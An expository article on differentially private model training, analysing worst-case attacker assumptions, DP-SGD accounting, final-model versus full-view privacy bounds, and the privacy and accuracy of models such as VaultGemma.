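# Worst-case adversaries in differentially private training, and the average-case and instance-specific alternatives

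## Differential privacy in training and what it assumes about the attacker

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one record in its input data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical releases from confidential databases. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) lists later deployments by the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft. In machine learning, the output is a trained model, and DP limits what anyone who has the model can learn from it about a single training record.

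Differentially private training adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one record, and this noise makes the model less accurate. The amount of noise comes from a proof that assumes a worst-case attacker, who knows every other record in the data and sees every step of training. Few real attackers know or see that much. Researchers have therefore asked whether real training runs leak less than the proof allows, and whether a guarantee with less extreme assumptions about the data or the attacker would give enough protection with less loss of accuracy.

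### Membership inference and the definition

The basic attack is membership inference. The attacker has a record, such as a patient's scan, and access to a model, and tries to tell whether the record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so a simple attack is to measure the model's error on the record and guess "member" if the error is low. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, learning that a patient's scan was in the training data reveals that patient's diagnosis.

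DP rules out reliable membership inference by comparing two hypothetical training runs. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they agree on everything else. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

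A small ε means that the two runs produce nearly the same distribution of models, so the model carries little evidence about which run took place. δ allows for rare outputs that reveal the record. For a dataset of n records, δ must be far below 1/n, because an algorithm that publishes one record at random meets the definition with δ = 1/n, as Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) point out in a footnote to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure DP.

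Some authors define neighbouring datasets by replacing one record, while others add or remove one, and this choice changes ε by a constant factor. Two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same definition of neighbours and the same definition of "record". The language model examples below illustrate the second condition.

### Turning ε into odds

An attacker who sees the trained model can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a record was in the training data. The update multiplies the prior odds by the probability of training producing that model with the record, divided by the probability without it. Pure DP caps this ratio at e^ε, so an attacker who starts with a 50% belief that the record was included can reach a belief of at most e^ε/(1+e^ε).

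| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest certainty from a 50% prior | Highest certainty from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, the attacker remains substantially uncertain whether a record was in the training data, but at ε = 8 the bound allows near-certainty, even about a record the attacker initially thought unlikely to be there. These are upper limits, and a given attack on a given model may fall far below them. The dispute over worst cases is mostly about how far below them attacks fall.

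Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, attains the ceiling exactly. A person with a sensitive yes-or-no answer flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again and answers according to the second flip. The reported answer is true three times in four, which makes the ratio 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) uses the same technique to argue that large values of ε can look worse than they are. If the secret is one of 3,790 emoji, reporting the true one three times in four requires an ε of about 9.3, and at ε = ln 3 the reported emoji is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. This argument holds when the attacker has to pick a secret out of thousands, but membership is a yes-or-no secret, so the table still applies to it.

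When δ is above zero, the ratio can exceed e^ε on some outputs. Sarwate and colleagues warn that δ is not equivalent to the probability of this happening, because an algorithm can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP even when the ratio exceeds e^ε with probability greater than δ.

The exact statement treats the attacker as someone running a statistical test. The attacker can err by accusing a non-member (a false positive) or by missing a member (a false negative). If FP and FN are the rates of these errors, (ε, δ)-DP is equivalent to two inequalities that every possible test must obey:

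FP + e^ε · FN ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · FP + FN ≥ 1 − δ.

The attacker cannot make both rates small. The inequality on the right implies that an attacker catches at most a share e^ε · FP + δ of members. An attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in 10,000 can therefore catch at most about 0.03% of members at ε = 1, and at most about 30% at ε = 8. An extension called f-DP replaces ε and δ with the whole curve of achievable error rates, and several recent proofs use it.

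### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction to shift the model's weights to reduce its error on the batch), moves the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. DP-SGD, the standard private method, changes this loop as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Each record enters independently with a small probability q, a scheme known as Poisson sampling.
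2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch, and shrink any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. After this clipping, no record can shift the sum of the gradients by more than C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the expected batch size, update the weights, and return to the sampling step.

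*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes how Google used the loop to train a language model with a billion weights. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 text sequences and σ of about 0.61. Across a billion coordinates, that noise has a total length of roughly 19,000C. The sum of the clipped gradients can reach about 518,000C, but only if they all point the same way. With a batch of a few thousand, the noise would have been much larger than the sum, which is why private training needs such large batches and so much computing power.

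Sampling also protects the record. If a step is (ε, δ)-DP for the records in its batch, drawing the batch at random with probability q improves the guarantee for the whole dataset to ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*). At ε = 1 and q = 1%, ε′ is about 0.017. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make up some 13 billion sequences, so a given sequence had about one chance in 25,000 of entering each batch and was used in about four steps. The protection from sampling depends on the attacker not knowing which steps used the sequence.

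Most implementations shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, because drawing records independently, as Poisson sampling requires, is slow on large datasets. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that these implementations usually report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given, although earlier work had shown that shuffling has weaker provable guarantees. VaultGemma's developers avoided this mismatch by building a close approximation of Poisson sampling into the data pipeline. When developers shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling, that ε may be too low even against the attacker the proof assumes.

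### Adding up the steps

Each training step leaks a little information about the training records, and the privacy guarantee has to cover the whole run. Composition is the rule for combining these leaks. It is calculated from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with the record and its probability without it. Over several steps the ratios multiply, so the privacy losses add.

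The simplest composition rule adds the worst cases, so k steps that are each (ε, δ)-DP are together (kε, kδ)-DP. Over 100,000 steps, that bound is too large to be useful. It is also far too pessimistic, because the privacy loss varies from step to step and is negative whenever the noise makes the wrong dataset look more likely. Strong composition uses this variation to give a total ε that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

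Most analyses of DP-SGD do the sum with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q and an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)], with x drawn from P.

As α approaches 1, this measure becomes the average privacy loss, and as α grows, it gives more weight to rare outputs with a high loss. It suits training because, at a fixed α, the bounds for successive steps add, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Two Gaussians with standard deviation σC and centres a distance C apart have divergence α/(2σ²), so T steps without sampling give Tα/(2σ²). A total of ρ at order α converts to ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) for any chosen δ, and software called a privacy accountant tries many orders and keeps the smallest ε. A related measure, zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), uses a single number that, multiplied by α, bounds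 the divergence at every order.

Newer accountants skip the conversion and compute the distribution of the total loss numerically. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, call the best of them "exact" and warn that a tighter accountant can make an identical training run look like an improvement. Better accounting can therefore do little more to lower the reported ε. If that ε overstates the leakage of a real run, the excess must come from the proof's assumptions about the data, the model and the attacker.

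### The worst cases inside the guarantee

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, write the true ε of an algorithm as the largest value that the logarithm of (Pr[A(D) ∈ S] − δ) / Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] can take over all neighbouring datasets and all output events S. The standard bound for DP-SGD covers that maximum and some further ones that the formula leaves implicit. The main alternatives each give up a different part of it:

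- Per-instance privacy measures the loss for one named record in one fixed dataset.
- Average-case privacy holds on average, or with high probability, over data from an assumed distribution.
- PAC privacy limits an attacker's success at a stated inference task, with noise that the trainer sets by simulating the algorithm on sampled data.
- Final-model guarantees keep the definition of DP but suppose that the attacker never sees the intermediate models, the successive versions of the weights before the last one.

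| Worst case | What the standard guarantee covers | What relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Every possible dataset, however contrived | Per-instance privacy fixes the dataset; average-case and PAC privacy assume a distribution |
| Record | Every record anyone could add, outliers included | Per-instance privacy names the record; average-case privacy covers typical ones |
| Output event | Every set of outputs, except for the allowance δ | PAC privacy considers only success at the stated task |
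| Loss function | Any gradients at all, once clipped | Many final-model proofs, which need convex or otherwise well-behaved losses |
| Attacker's knowledge | All the other records | Average-case and PAC privacy; standard DP measured against less informed attackers |
| Attacker's view | Every intermediate model | Final-model guarantees |

The worst cases over dataset, record and event are part of the definition, which requires the inequality to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every event. The worst case over the attacker's knowledge follows from these, because an inequality that holds for each fixed pair D and D′ also holds against an attacker who knows both datasets completely and is uncertain only about which one the trainer used.

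The assumptions about the loss function and the attacker's view come from the usual privacy proof for DP-SGD, not from the definition of DP. The proof relies only on clipping and noise, so it covers gradients that no real network would produce. It also bounds the privacy loss of each noisy update and adds up the bounds, which treats the entire sequence of models as the output. Modi and colleagues note that a trainer can often limit the output to the final model by computing the gradients in-house and publishing no checkpoints. The true ε for the final model is no larger than for the full sequence, but whether it is usefully smaller depends on the training algorithm. Per-instance, average-case and PAC privacy instead change the definition of DP, and therefore what a trainer can promise the people in the data.

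Ertan and van Dijk argue that the standard worst-case attacker model is the main limit on differentially private training. They prove that for one pass over shuffled data in M batches, either the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the attacker's error curve differs from random guessing by at least a certain amount. With 1,000 batches, either σ is at least 0.27 or an attacker can hold both the false positive and false negative rates to about 28%. They also find that noise at the threshold reduces accuracy considerably. However, error rates of 28% correspond to an ε of about 1, which is stricter than the ε reported for almost any large model, so the theorem by itself rules out little that trainers attempt. Their proof also does not establish that a weaker attacker would learn less.

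Cyffers points to two properties that come with worst-case assumptions and are a reason to keep them. Later processing of a private output cannot weaken its guarantee, and the total privacy loss can still be computed after another private algorithm is run on the same data. Older methods lack the second property. For example, k-anonymity, which makes each person in a table indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, can fail after two releases of the same data. Cyffers asks that any proposed replacement for DP state whether it keeps both properties, which is a fair demand for data that an organisation will use again.

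### What private training costs now

Image classifiers trained with a strong privacy guarantee are still rarely accurate enough to be useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Modi and colleagues put the best accuracy at about 60% for ε near 1 and a little over 80% for ε near 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy. The figures date from 2021 and 2022, but Modi and colleagues still used them in 2026 to describe the state of the art. On the much larger ImageNet, the best private model trained from scratch reaches 39.2% at ε = 8, compared with a non-private record that Cyffers puts at around 90%. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), which introduced a new private optimiser, reported accuracy slightly below 39.2%.

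Pre-training on public data closes most of the gap on these benchmarks. DeepMind (2022) reported 86.7% on ImageNet at ε = 8 after pre-training on a different dataset. This protects only the fine-tuning data, and the public images often resemble the private ones. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore tested medical images, which look like neither. They measured AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs, their best model without public data scored 67.4 at ε = 8, and their best model with ImageNet pre-training scored 80.8. Without privacy, the same two models scored 69.3 and 83.6, only 1.9 and 2.8 points higher, while the best non-private system scores 95.1. Much of the performance lost to privacy therefore comes from stronger methods that private training has so far been unable to use, and comparing one model with and without noise doesn't measure that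 loss.

Narrower guarantees also allow higher accuracy. Rao and colleagues report 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, more than twenty percentage points above the DP-SGD figure, with a method that protects the images but leaves their labels public. Because the method protects only part of each record, the result does not show that the standard guarantee can be met with less loss of accuracy.

For language models the main reference point is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025 as the largest open model trained with DP from the start. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, was still presenting it the following June as Google's proof that DP works at production scale. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers compared it with the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

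| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team sum this up as a lag of roughly five years. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from that model's newer training recipe, so the table somewhat overstates the effect of privacy alone. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement also lists less stable training, much larger batches and more computation as drawbacks, which benchmark scores do not measure.

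VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to a single record, defined as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers' sampling could draw the same document up to seven times, and every copy counts as a separate record. For seven copies of a text, the pure-DP bound rises to ε = 14, which is too weak to be useful in practice. The developers tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested the model where the guarantee is weakest, on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of the same size. VaultGemma's training data is not public, so nobody outside Google can confirm that it contained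 these passages. The guarantee does permit such a result, because it protects each sequence separately and weakens when a text recurs in several.

Reported budgets vary widely. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend that image benchmarks use ε of 1, 3, 5 and 8, which covers the range the field usually considers. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, and Modi and colleagues call the worst-case meaning of such a guarantee "dubious". If the true leakage is much smaller, models with a large reported ε are safer than they look, and trainers could perhaps add less noise. Audits, which attack a training method to find a lower bound on its leakage, have so far given little reason to believe this of DP-SGD itself.

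For production models in Google's keyboard app, Gboard, the unit of privacy is a person's whole device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new English model was trained with a zCDP budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for its predecessor, with no significant change in typing speed. Under the standard conversion, these budgets correspond to ε of about 4.7 and 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The training method is related to DP-SGD but correlates the noise across rounds, and the models have at most 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's.

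The saving came from spacing out each device's contributions, which the training program can do because devices upload encrypted data in advance to sealed hardware on Google's servers. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, no device took part more than three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. The proof still assumes that the operator can see which uploads enter each round, because that is currently true. Daly and colleagues expect that hiding this would further lower the provable privacy budget at the same noise level.

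## Whether concealing the intermediate models provably reduces leakage

The case for a smaller ε starts from the difference between the attacker in the proof and the attacker in practice. It usually runs as follows:

1. The standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes a full-view attacker, who sees every intermediate model.
2. Most trainers release only the final model, so they face a final-model attacker.
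3. Therefore the true privacy loss of most training runs is smaller than the reported ε.

The first premise is true of the standard proof, and the second is true of many releases, but not all. Even if both hold, the conclusion does not follow, because a final-model attacker learns at most as much as a full-view attacker but may learn just as much. It would follow only if later training steps also erased or masked what earlier steps revealed, which depends mainly on the shape of the loss function.

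### Who sees the intermediate models

Federated learning is the clearest exception to the second premise. A server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains on its own data, and the server combines their updates. The server sees every intermediate model, and a device that takes part in several rounds sees some of them. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof that concealment helps, and points out that concealment rules out this kind of sharing. *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) excludes from its guarantee both federated learning with an aggregator that the participants do not trust and systems that log intermediate checkpoints, and states that the standard accounting remains necessary for them.

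Published checkpoints are another exception, and a trainer can create one unintentionally. If a company releases a model, trains it further on the same data and releases the result, the first release is an intermediate model of the longer run.

A training run can also release several intermediate models, or their average, instead of one model or all of them. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for these cases in linear regression. Checkpoints from before the step that used a record carry no information about it, so the privacy loss depends on the later checkpoints. A checkpoint released soon after that step can reveal information that the rest of training would have hidden.

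A final-model guarantee therefore depends partly on security, because its ε holds only while the checkpoints and logs stay secret or after the trainer has deleted them. The standard ε holds even if all of them leak.

### How later noise hides an earlier record

Feldman and colleagues study a simple form of noisy training that makes one pass over n records, using one record per step. Each step moves the weights along the record's gradient, which has length at most L, at learning rate η. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ησ. The loss must be convex (it never curves downward) and smooth (its gradient changes no faster than some rate β). If η is at most 2/β, a gradient step on such a loss never moves two models further apart. Such a map is called a contraction, even if it only keeps distances the same.

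Two runs on datasets that differ only in record t, with the same starting weights and record order, are identical until step t. At that step the two gradients differ by at most 2L, so the models move apart by at most 2ηL. After that, both runs apply the same gradient steps, which cannot widen the gap, and every step adds fresh noise.

A full-view attacker can compare the models just before and just after step t, so it has to detect a gap of 2ηL through the noise of a single step. The Rényi divergence at order α is then 2αL²/σ². A final-model attacker has to detect what is left of that gap through the noise of all the remaining steps. This is hard to analyse directly because the gradient steps between noise additions can make the distribution of models complicated.

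Feldman and colleagues solve the problem with a hybrid measure, the shifted Rényi divergence. For a shift z, it is the smallest divergence that remains after moving every outcome of one distribution by at most z, so a gap of up to z costs nothing for the time being. Two rules describe how it changes during training:

- A gradient step that is the same in both runs does not increase it. At step t, where the gradients differ, the shift has to grow by 2ηL.
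- Adding noise allows the proof to reduce the shift by any amount a, at a cost of αa²/(2η²σ²).

The gap opens at step t and must close by step n, which leaves m = n + 1 − t noisy steps in which to remove it. The proof removes 2ηL/m at each. Each reduction adds divergence proportional to the square of its size, so m small reductions together add only 1/m as much as one large one. The divergence for record t is therefore at most 2αL²/(mσ²).

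Unlike the protection from sampling, this protection holds even if the order of the records is public. Feldman and colleagues suggest that it would suit some distributed training, because participants would not have to hide when they contributed, as long as the model stayed hidden for enough steps. The method also works when the noise in a single step is too weak to give much privacy, where sampling helps little.

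But the protection is very uneven. The first record's privacy loss is 1/n of the last record's, and hiding the intermediate models does not reduce the last record's loss at all. A differential privacy guarantee has to cover the worst-placed record, so this result alone does not lower the ε of a run with a fixed order. Feldman and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to stop training at a random step, which lowers every record's bound to about 4αL² ln n/(nσ²) if σ is large enough. With 10,000 records this is about 0.2% of the full-view figure for one step, but on average the run uses only half of the data. The other is to finish training on public records from the same distribution, which need no protection. With m public records, the error from the privacy noise falls by a factor of √m.

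### A one-dimensional example

The effect is easiest to calculate for a model with a single weight and a quadratic loss. Suppose each step multiplies any difference between two runs by 0.9 and adds noise with variance s². A record used only in the first of 51 steps shifts the weight by Δ. After the remaining 50 steps, the shift is 0.9⁵⁰Δ, or about 0.5% of Δ, and the accumulated noise has variance s²(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 5.3s². For two Gaussians with the same variance, the Rényi divergence is proportional to the squared shift divided by the variance. The divergence for an attacker who sees only the final model is therefore 0.00515²/5.26, or about 1/200,000, of the divergence for one who sees every intermediate model.

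Other multipliers give very different results. In the table below, one unit is the divergence that a full-view attacker gets from a single use of the record.

| Effect of each step on a difference | One use, 50 steps before the end | A use in each of T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it to 0.9 (loss curves upward) | 0.000005 | Levels off at 19 |
| Leaves it unchanged (constant slope) | 0.02 | T |
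| Stretches it to 1.1 (loss curves downward) | 0.17 | Levels off at 21 |
| Full-view attacker, for comparison | 1 | T |

When the slope is constant, hiding the intermediate models does not reduce leakage for a record used at every step. The shifts add up to TΔ and the noise variance to Ts², so the squared shift divided by the variance is T times Δ²/s², exactly what an attacker who sees every model gets. If the record is used only once, early in training, its leakage does fall, but only to 1/51 of Δ²/s², consistent with the result of Feldman and colleagues.

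On a loss that curves downward, training magnifies the early noise and the early shift together, so the trace of an old record stays at about 0.17 units however long training continues. The total leakage from repeated use of a record still levels off, so a downward curve does not by itself make concealment useless. But the example covers only linear updates, and a neural network's loss can depend on the current weights in far more complicated ways.

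Releasing the model after the first step would return the middle column to 1 in every row.

### Convex losses and bounds that stop growing

Under the standard accounting, a longer run always has a larger Rényi loss. In 2021 Chourasia, Ye and Shokri proved that the loss to a final-model attacker can instead level off. Their theorem covers training in which every step uses the whole dataset and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at a rate of at least λ in every direction. Gradient steps on such a loss shrink differences by a fixed proportion, as in the first row of the table. After K steps the bound is

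(αS²/(λσ²n²)) · (1 − e^(−ληK/2)),

where S limits how much one record can change the summed gradient, and each step adds noise with variance 2ησ². As K grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the bound stops rising.

Real training uses batches, and extending the theorem to them is not straightforward. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) first shows that a naive extension levels off at a value much worse than the standard bound. It then separately tracks steps whose batch contains the record, which add a fixed amount to the divergence, and the remaining steps, which reduce it because noise blurs the existing difference and the batch adds nothing new to it. Over many passes through the data, the additions and reductions balance.

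In one setting they plot, training uses 50 records in batches of two, and each step multiplies differences by at most 0.98. At Rényi order 10, the privacy loss to a full-view attacker grows by 0.05 per pass, reaching 5 after 100 passes in a fixed order. For the final model alone, their formula levels off at about 0.058 for records in the last batch and 0.009 for records in the first. Even for the worst-placed records, the loss after 100 passes is therefore only slightly more than the full-view loss after one.

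The reduction in the bound comes from repeated passes over the data. After a single pass, the bound for the last batch is 0.05 whether or not the intermediate models are concealed. Ye and Shokri therefore recommend their analysis for training that converges slowly, and find that the standard accounting is nearly as good when a few passes are enough.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity. Their losses are convex and smooth, and after each step the trainer moves the weights back into a bounded region of diameter D if they have left it. With gradients of length at most L, the bound after T steps is, up to a constant factor,

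(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, Dn/(Lη)}.

Whatever happened before the last T₀ steps, the two runs are at most D apart when those steps begin, because neither can leave the region. The proof therefore only has to bound the privacy loss from that point, which has two parts. The record's influence during the last T₀ steps adds a loss proportional to T₀, as in the standard accounting. The initial gap of up to D adds a loss proportional to D²/T₀, by the method of Feldman and colleagues. The two parts balance when T₀ is about Dn/(Lη), and training for longer than that does not increase the bound.

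Most training runs end long before this threshold. The ratio D/(Lη) is the number of full-length gradient steps needed to cross the region. If it is 100 and the dataset has 50,000 records, the bound stops growing after about five million steps. With batches of 500, that is 50,000 passes over the data, whereas VaultGemma was trained on each sequence about four times. Altschuler and Talwar also prove a matching lower bound for a wide range of settings, so below the threshold, the final model for some convex losses leaks as much as the standard accounting allows, up to a constant factor. The constant-slope row of the table shows why.

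The result is much more useful when the loss is strongly convex, because the threshold then grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size rather than in proportion to it. At a suitable learning rate, the threshold is roughly the condition number (the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest) times logarithmic factors. With a condition number of 1,000, the bound would level off after thousands or tens of thousands of steps.

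Linear regression is simple enough that Lin and colleagues can estimate the leakage directly, whereas other work only bounds it. They approximate one pass of noisy training on regularised least squares by a continuous random process. If two runs use data that differ in one record, the gap between them decays exponentially after the step that uses that record. In a simulation with 1,000 weights and 1,500 records, the privacy loss rose at first and then levelled off, and at similar accuracy it was below the bound of Ye and Shokri. These estimates rest on a conjecture, supported by the simulations, that the continuous process and the real algorithm have the same distribution in high dimensions. They also use the worst pair of records found in one dataset, whereas differential privacy covers every possible pair.

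The convex theorems apply to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which is strongly convex, and to training only the last layer of a pre-trained network in the same way. Their assumptions fail for a whole network. Altschuler and Talwar explain that their method then fails too, because a non-convex loss can have several valleys. Training moves two models on either side of a ridge into different valleys, so a tiny difference between them becomes a large one. They write that extending the result to deep networks seems to need new techniques, "if even true".

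### A loss function that remembers every step

No proof that concealing the intermediate models reduces leakage can cover every loss. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the models together, without changing the clipping, noise or sampling of DP-SGD.

The construction starts from a full-view attacker's best test, which depends only on the sum of the privacy losses (log-likelihood ratios) of the observed updates. Annamalai's loss function makes the training process calculate this sum and store it in the model.

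The model is a single number. Its tens and higher digits hold the running total, and the remainder holds the newest noisy observation. Suppose that σ = 1, that a record enters a batch with probability 0.1, and that the weight is now 341.7. The next gradient step does the following:

1. It rounds the weight to the nearest ten and reads 340 as a running total of 0.34. The remainder, 1.7, is the latest observation.
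2. It computes the log-likelihood ratio for 1.7, which is about 0.21.
3. It adds 210 to the weight, so that the total becomes 0.55, and subtracts the old observation of 1.7.
4. The new batch and its noise then supply the next observation in the lower digits.

DP-SGD's noise and clipping could both disrupt this. Noise could corrupt the stored total, so Annamalai keeps it in digits too large for the noise to change, except on rare occasions. Clipping would shrink a gradient of 210, so each record in the batch contributes a tiny share, and the shares add up to 210. This requires an enormous dataset. The experiments used ten billion records with the value 0, and the attacker had to tell whether the data also contained one record with the value 1.

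Annamalai ran the training 10,000 times, half of them with the extra record, and repeated the experiment five times. For guarantees of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, the leakage measured from the final model matched the theoretical value for an attacker who sees every intermediate model. This held even in settings where the final model would have leaked much less under a linear loss.

The counterexample rules out any proof that, for every loss function, DP-SGD leaks less to an attacker who sees only the final model. A trainer who keeps the intermediate models secret therefore cannot report a smaller ε without also showing something about the loss.

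A theorem for ordinary networks remains possible. Annamalai leaves open whether standard losses, such as cross-entropy with ReLU activation, have some property that prevents the weights from storing such a record. The counterexample also does not contradict later theorems that assume a smooth loss, because the rounding in its constructed loss makes the gradient jump at certain weights.

A privacy guarantee that restricts the loss function would be more meaningful than one that restricts the data, because the trainer chooses the loss and can publish it, whereas nobody can promise that the next person's record will be typical. But a network's loss also depends on its training records, and differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset. A theorem for ordinary networks would therefore have to show that no set of records could turn standard training into a tally like Annamalai's.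 Attacks on ordinary networks usually recover less from the final model than the standard bound allows, but those results don't prove that the same is true for all datasets.

### Attempts at non-convex losses

It is easy to obtain a privacy bound that stops growing for any loss if the weights must stay within a ball of radius R. Two runs are then at most 2R apart, and the noise from the last step alone partly hides a gap of that size. Chien, Chen and Li (2026) use this bound as a baseline in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* and note that it is weaker than the standard accounting for most practical training lengths. A non-convex bound is therefore useful only if it levels off low enough, and soon enough, to improve on the standard ε.

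Earlier work had already weakened the assumptions for ordinary noisy training. Asoodeh and Diaz argued in 2023 that the loss might converge without convexity. In 2025, Chien and Li replaced convexity and smoothness with a milder condition on how abruptly the gradient can change. Chen and colleagues object that the resulting bound depends on constants that are hard to estimate for a deep network.

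Chien and colleagues (2026) study zeroth-order training, which does not compute gradients. The algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and uses the difference in loss to decide how far to move along that direction. It needs much less memory than DP-SGD, which computes a separate gradient for each record. Other researchers have used it to privately fine-tune models with more than 60 billion weights. Only one number per direction depends on the data, so the most efficient method adds noise to that number alone.

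This noise complicates a final-model proof because the method of Feldman and colleagues removes a gap between two runs with noise that points in all directions, which noise along one random line cannot do. Chien and colleagues therefore add a small part of the noise to every coordinate, while most of it can still go into the chosen directions. A zeroth-order step also keeps two runs close together only with high probability, so they construct an imaginary third run between the two real ones and add to δ the probability that this construction fails.

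For smooth, strongly convex losses on a bounded region, the resulting ε stops growing with training length. It settles at a lower value when the algorithm tries more directions per step, though the standard accounting does not show this reduction. Trying more directions also takes more computation. With a condition number of 10, a million weights, 10,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the closed-form version of the theorem requires about 18,000 directions per step, each needing two evaluations of the loss.

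The theorem extends to non-convex losses that are smooth and have bounded slopes, but there is no formula for the bound in that case, so the trainer has to search numerically for the best one. Chien and colleagues report numerical cases in which this bound improves on the standard accounting. Without convexity, each step can stretch the gap that the noise has to remove, as in the third row of the table, so the improvement depends on how sharply the loss curves. To use the result, a trainer would need a proven limit on the curvature of the whole network, which the theorem does not supply.

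Chen and colleagues take a different route and redesign training so that the published model has a convex problem to solve. Their method, differentially private decoupled training (DP-DT), keeps one global model for release and a set of auxiliary models that are never released. Each step has three parts:

1. The trainer resets every auxiliary model to the current global model.
2. Each auxiliary model takes a training step on its own share of the batch, without noise. The trainer limits how far this step can pull the global model.
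3. The global model moves towards the auxiliary models, and Gaussian noise goes into this move.

The pull on the global model comes from a quadratic penalty on its distance from the auxiliary models. A quadratic is strongly convex, so Chen and colleagues apply the analysis of Ye and Shokri to the global model even though the network's own loss is not convex. In their calculations with constant noise, the privacy loss levels off as training continues. The reported accuracies, in per cent, are far above those of DP-SGD:

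| Task | Without privacy | DP-SGD | DP-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.85 | 43.64 (ε = 1.00) | 82.59 (ε = 0.64) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 65.44 | 14.57 (ε = 2.00) | 51.48 (ε = 1.51) |
| ImageNet-100 (a subset of ImageNet) | 60.38 | 16.28 (ε = 4.05) | 53.62 (ε = 4.05) |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 93.92 | 50.51 (ε = 2.04) | 92.54 (ε = 2.04) |

The comparison somewhat overstates DP-DT's advantage. Other researchers have reached about 60% on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at ε near 1, and 50.51% on a two-class task is no better than guessing. Even so, 82.59% at ε = 0.64 would be a very large advance if the guarantee held.

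The proof does not establish the guarantee, because it treats the auxiliary models as fixed when the algorithm resets them. Its central lemma states that each step multiplies the difference between two global models by 1 − η, where η is the global learning rate. That would be true if both global models moved towards the same auxiliary models. But DP-DT first resets the auxiliary models to the global model, so two runs with different global models also have different auxiliary models. Each global model then moves towards copies of itself, which does not bring the two runs closer together. The experiments used a global learning rate of 0.99, for which the lemma implies that each step removes 99% of any difference.

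Substituting the reset into the update gives a rescaled gradient step on the network's ordinary loss, plus a correction term. Because this is not a step on a convex problem, the reason to expect differences to shrink no longer holds.

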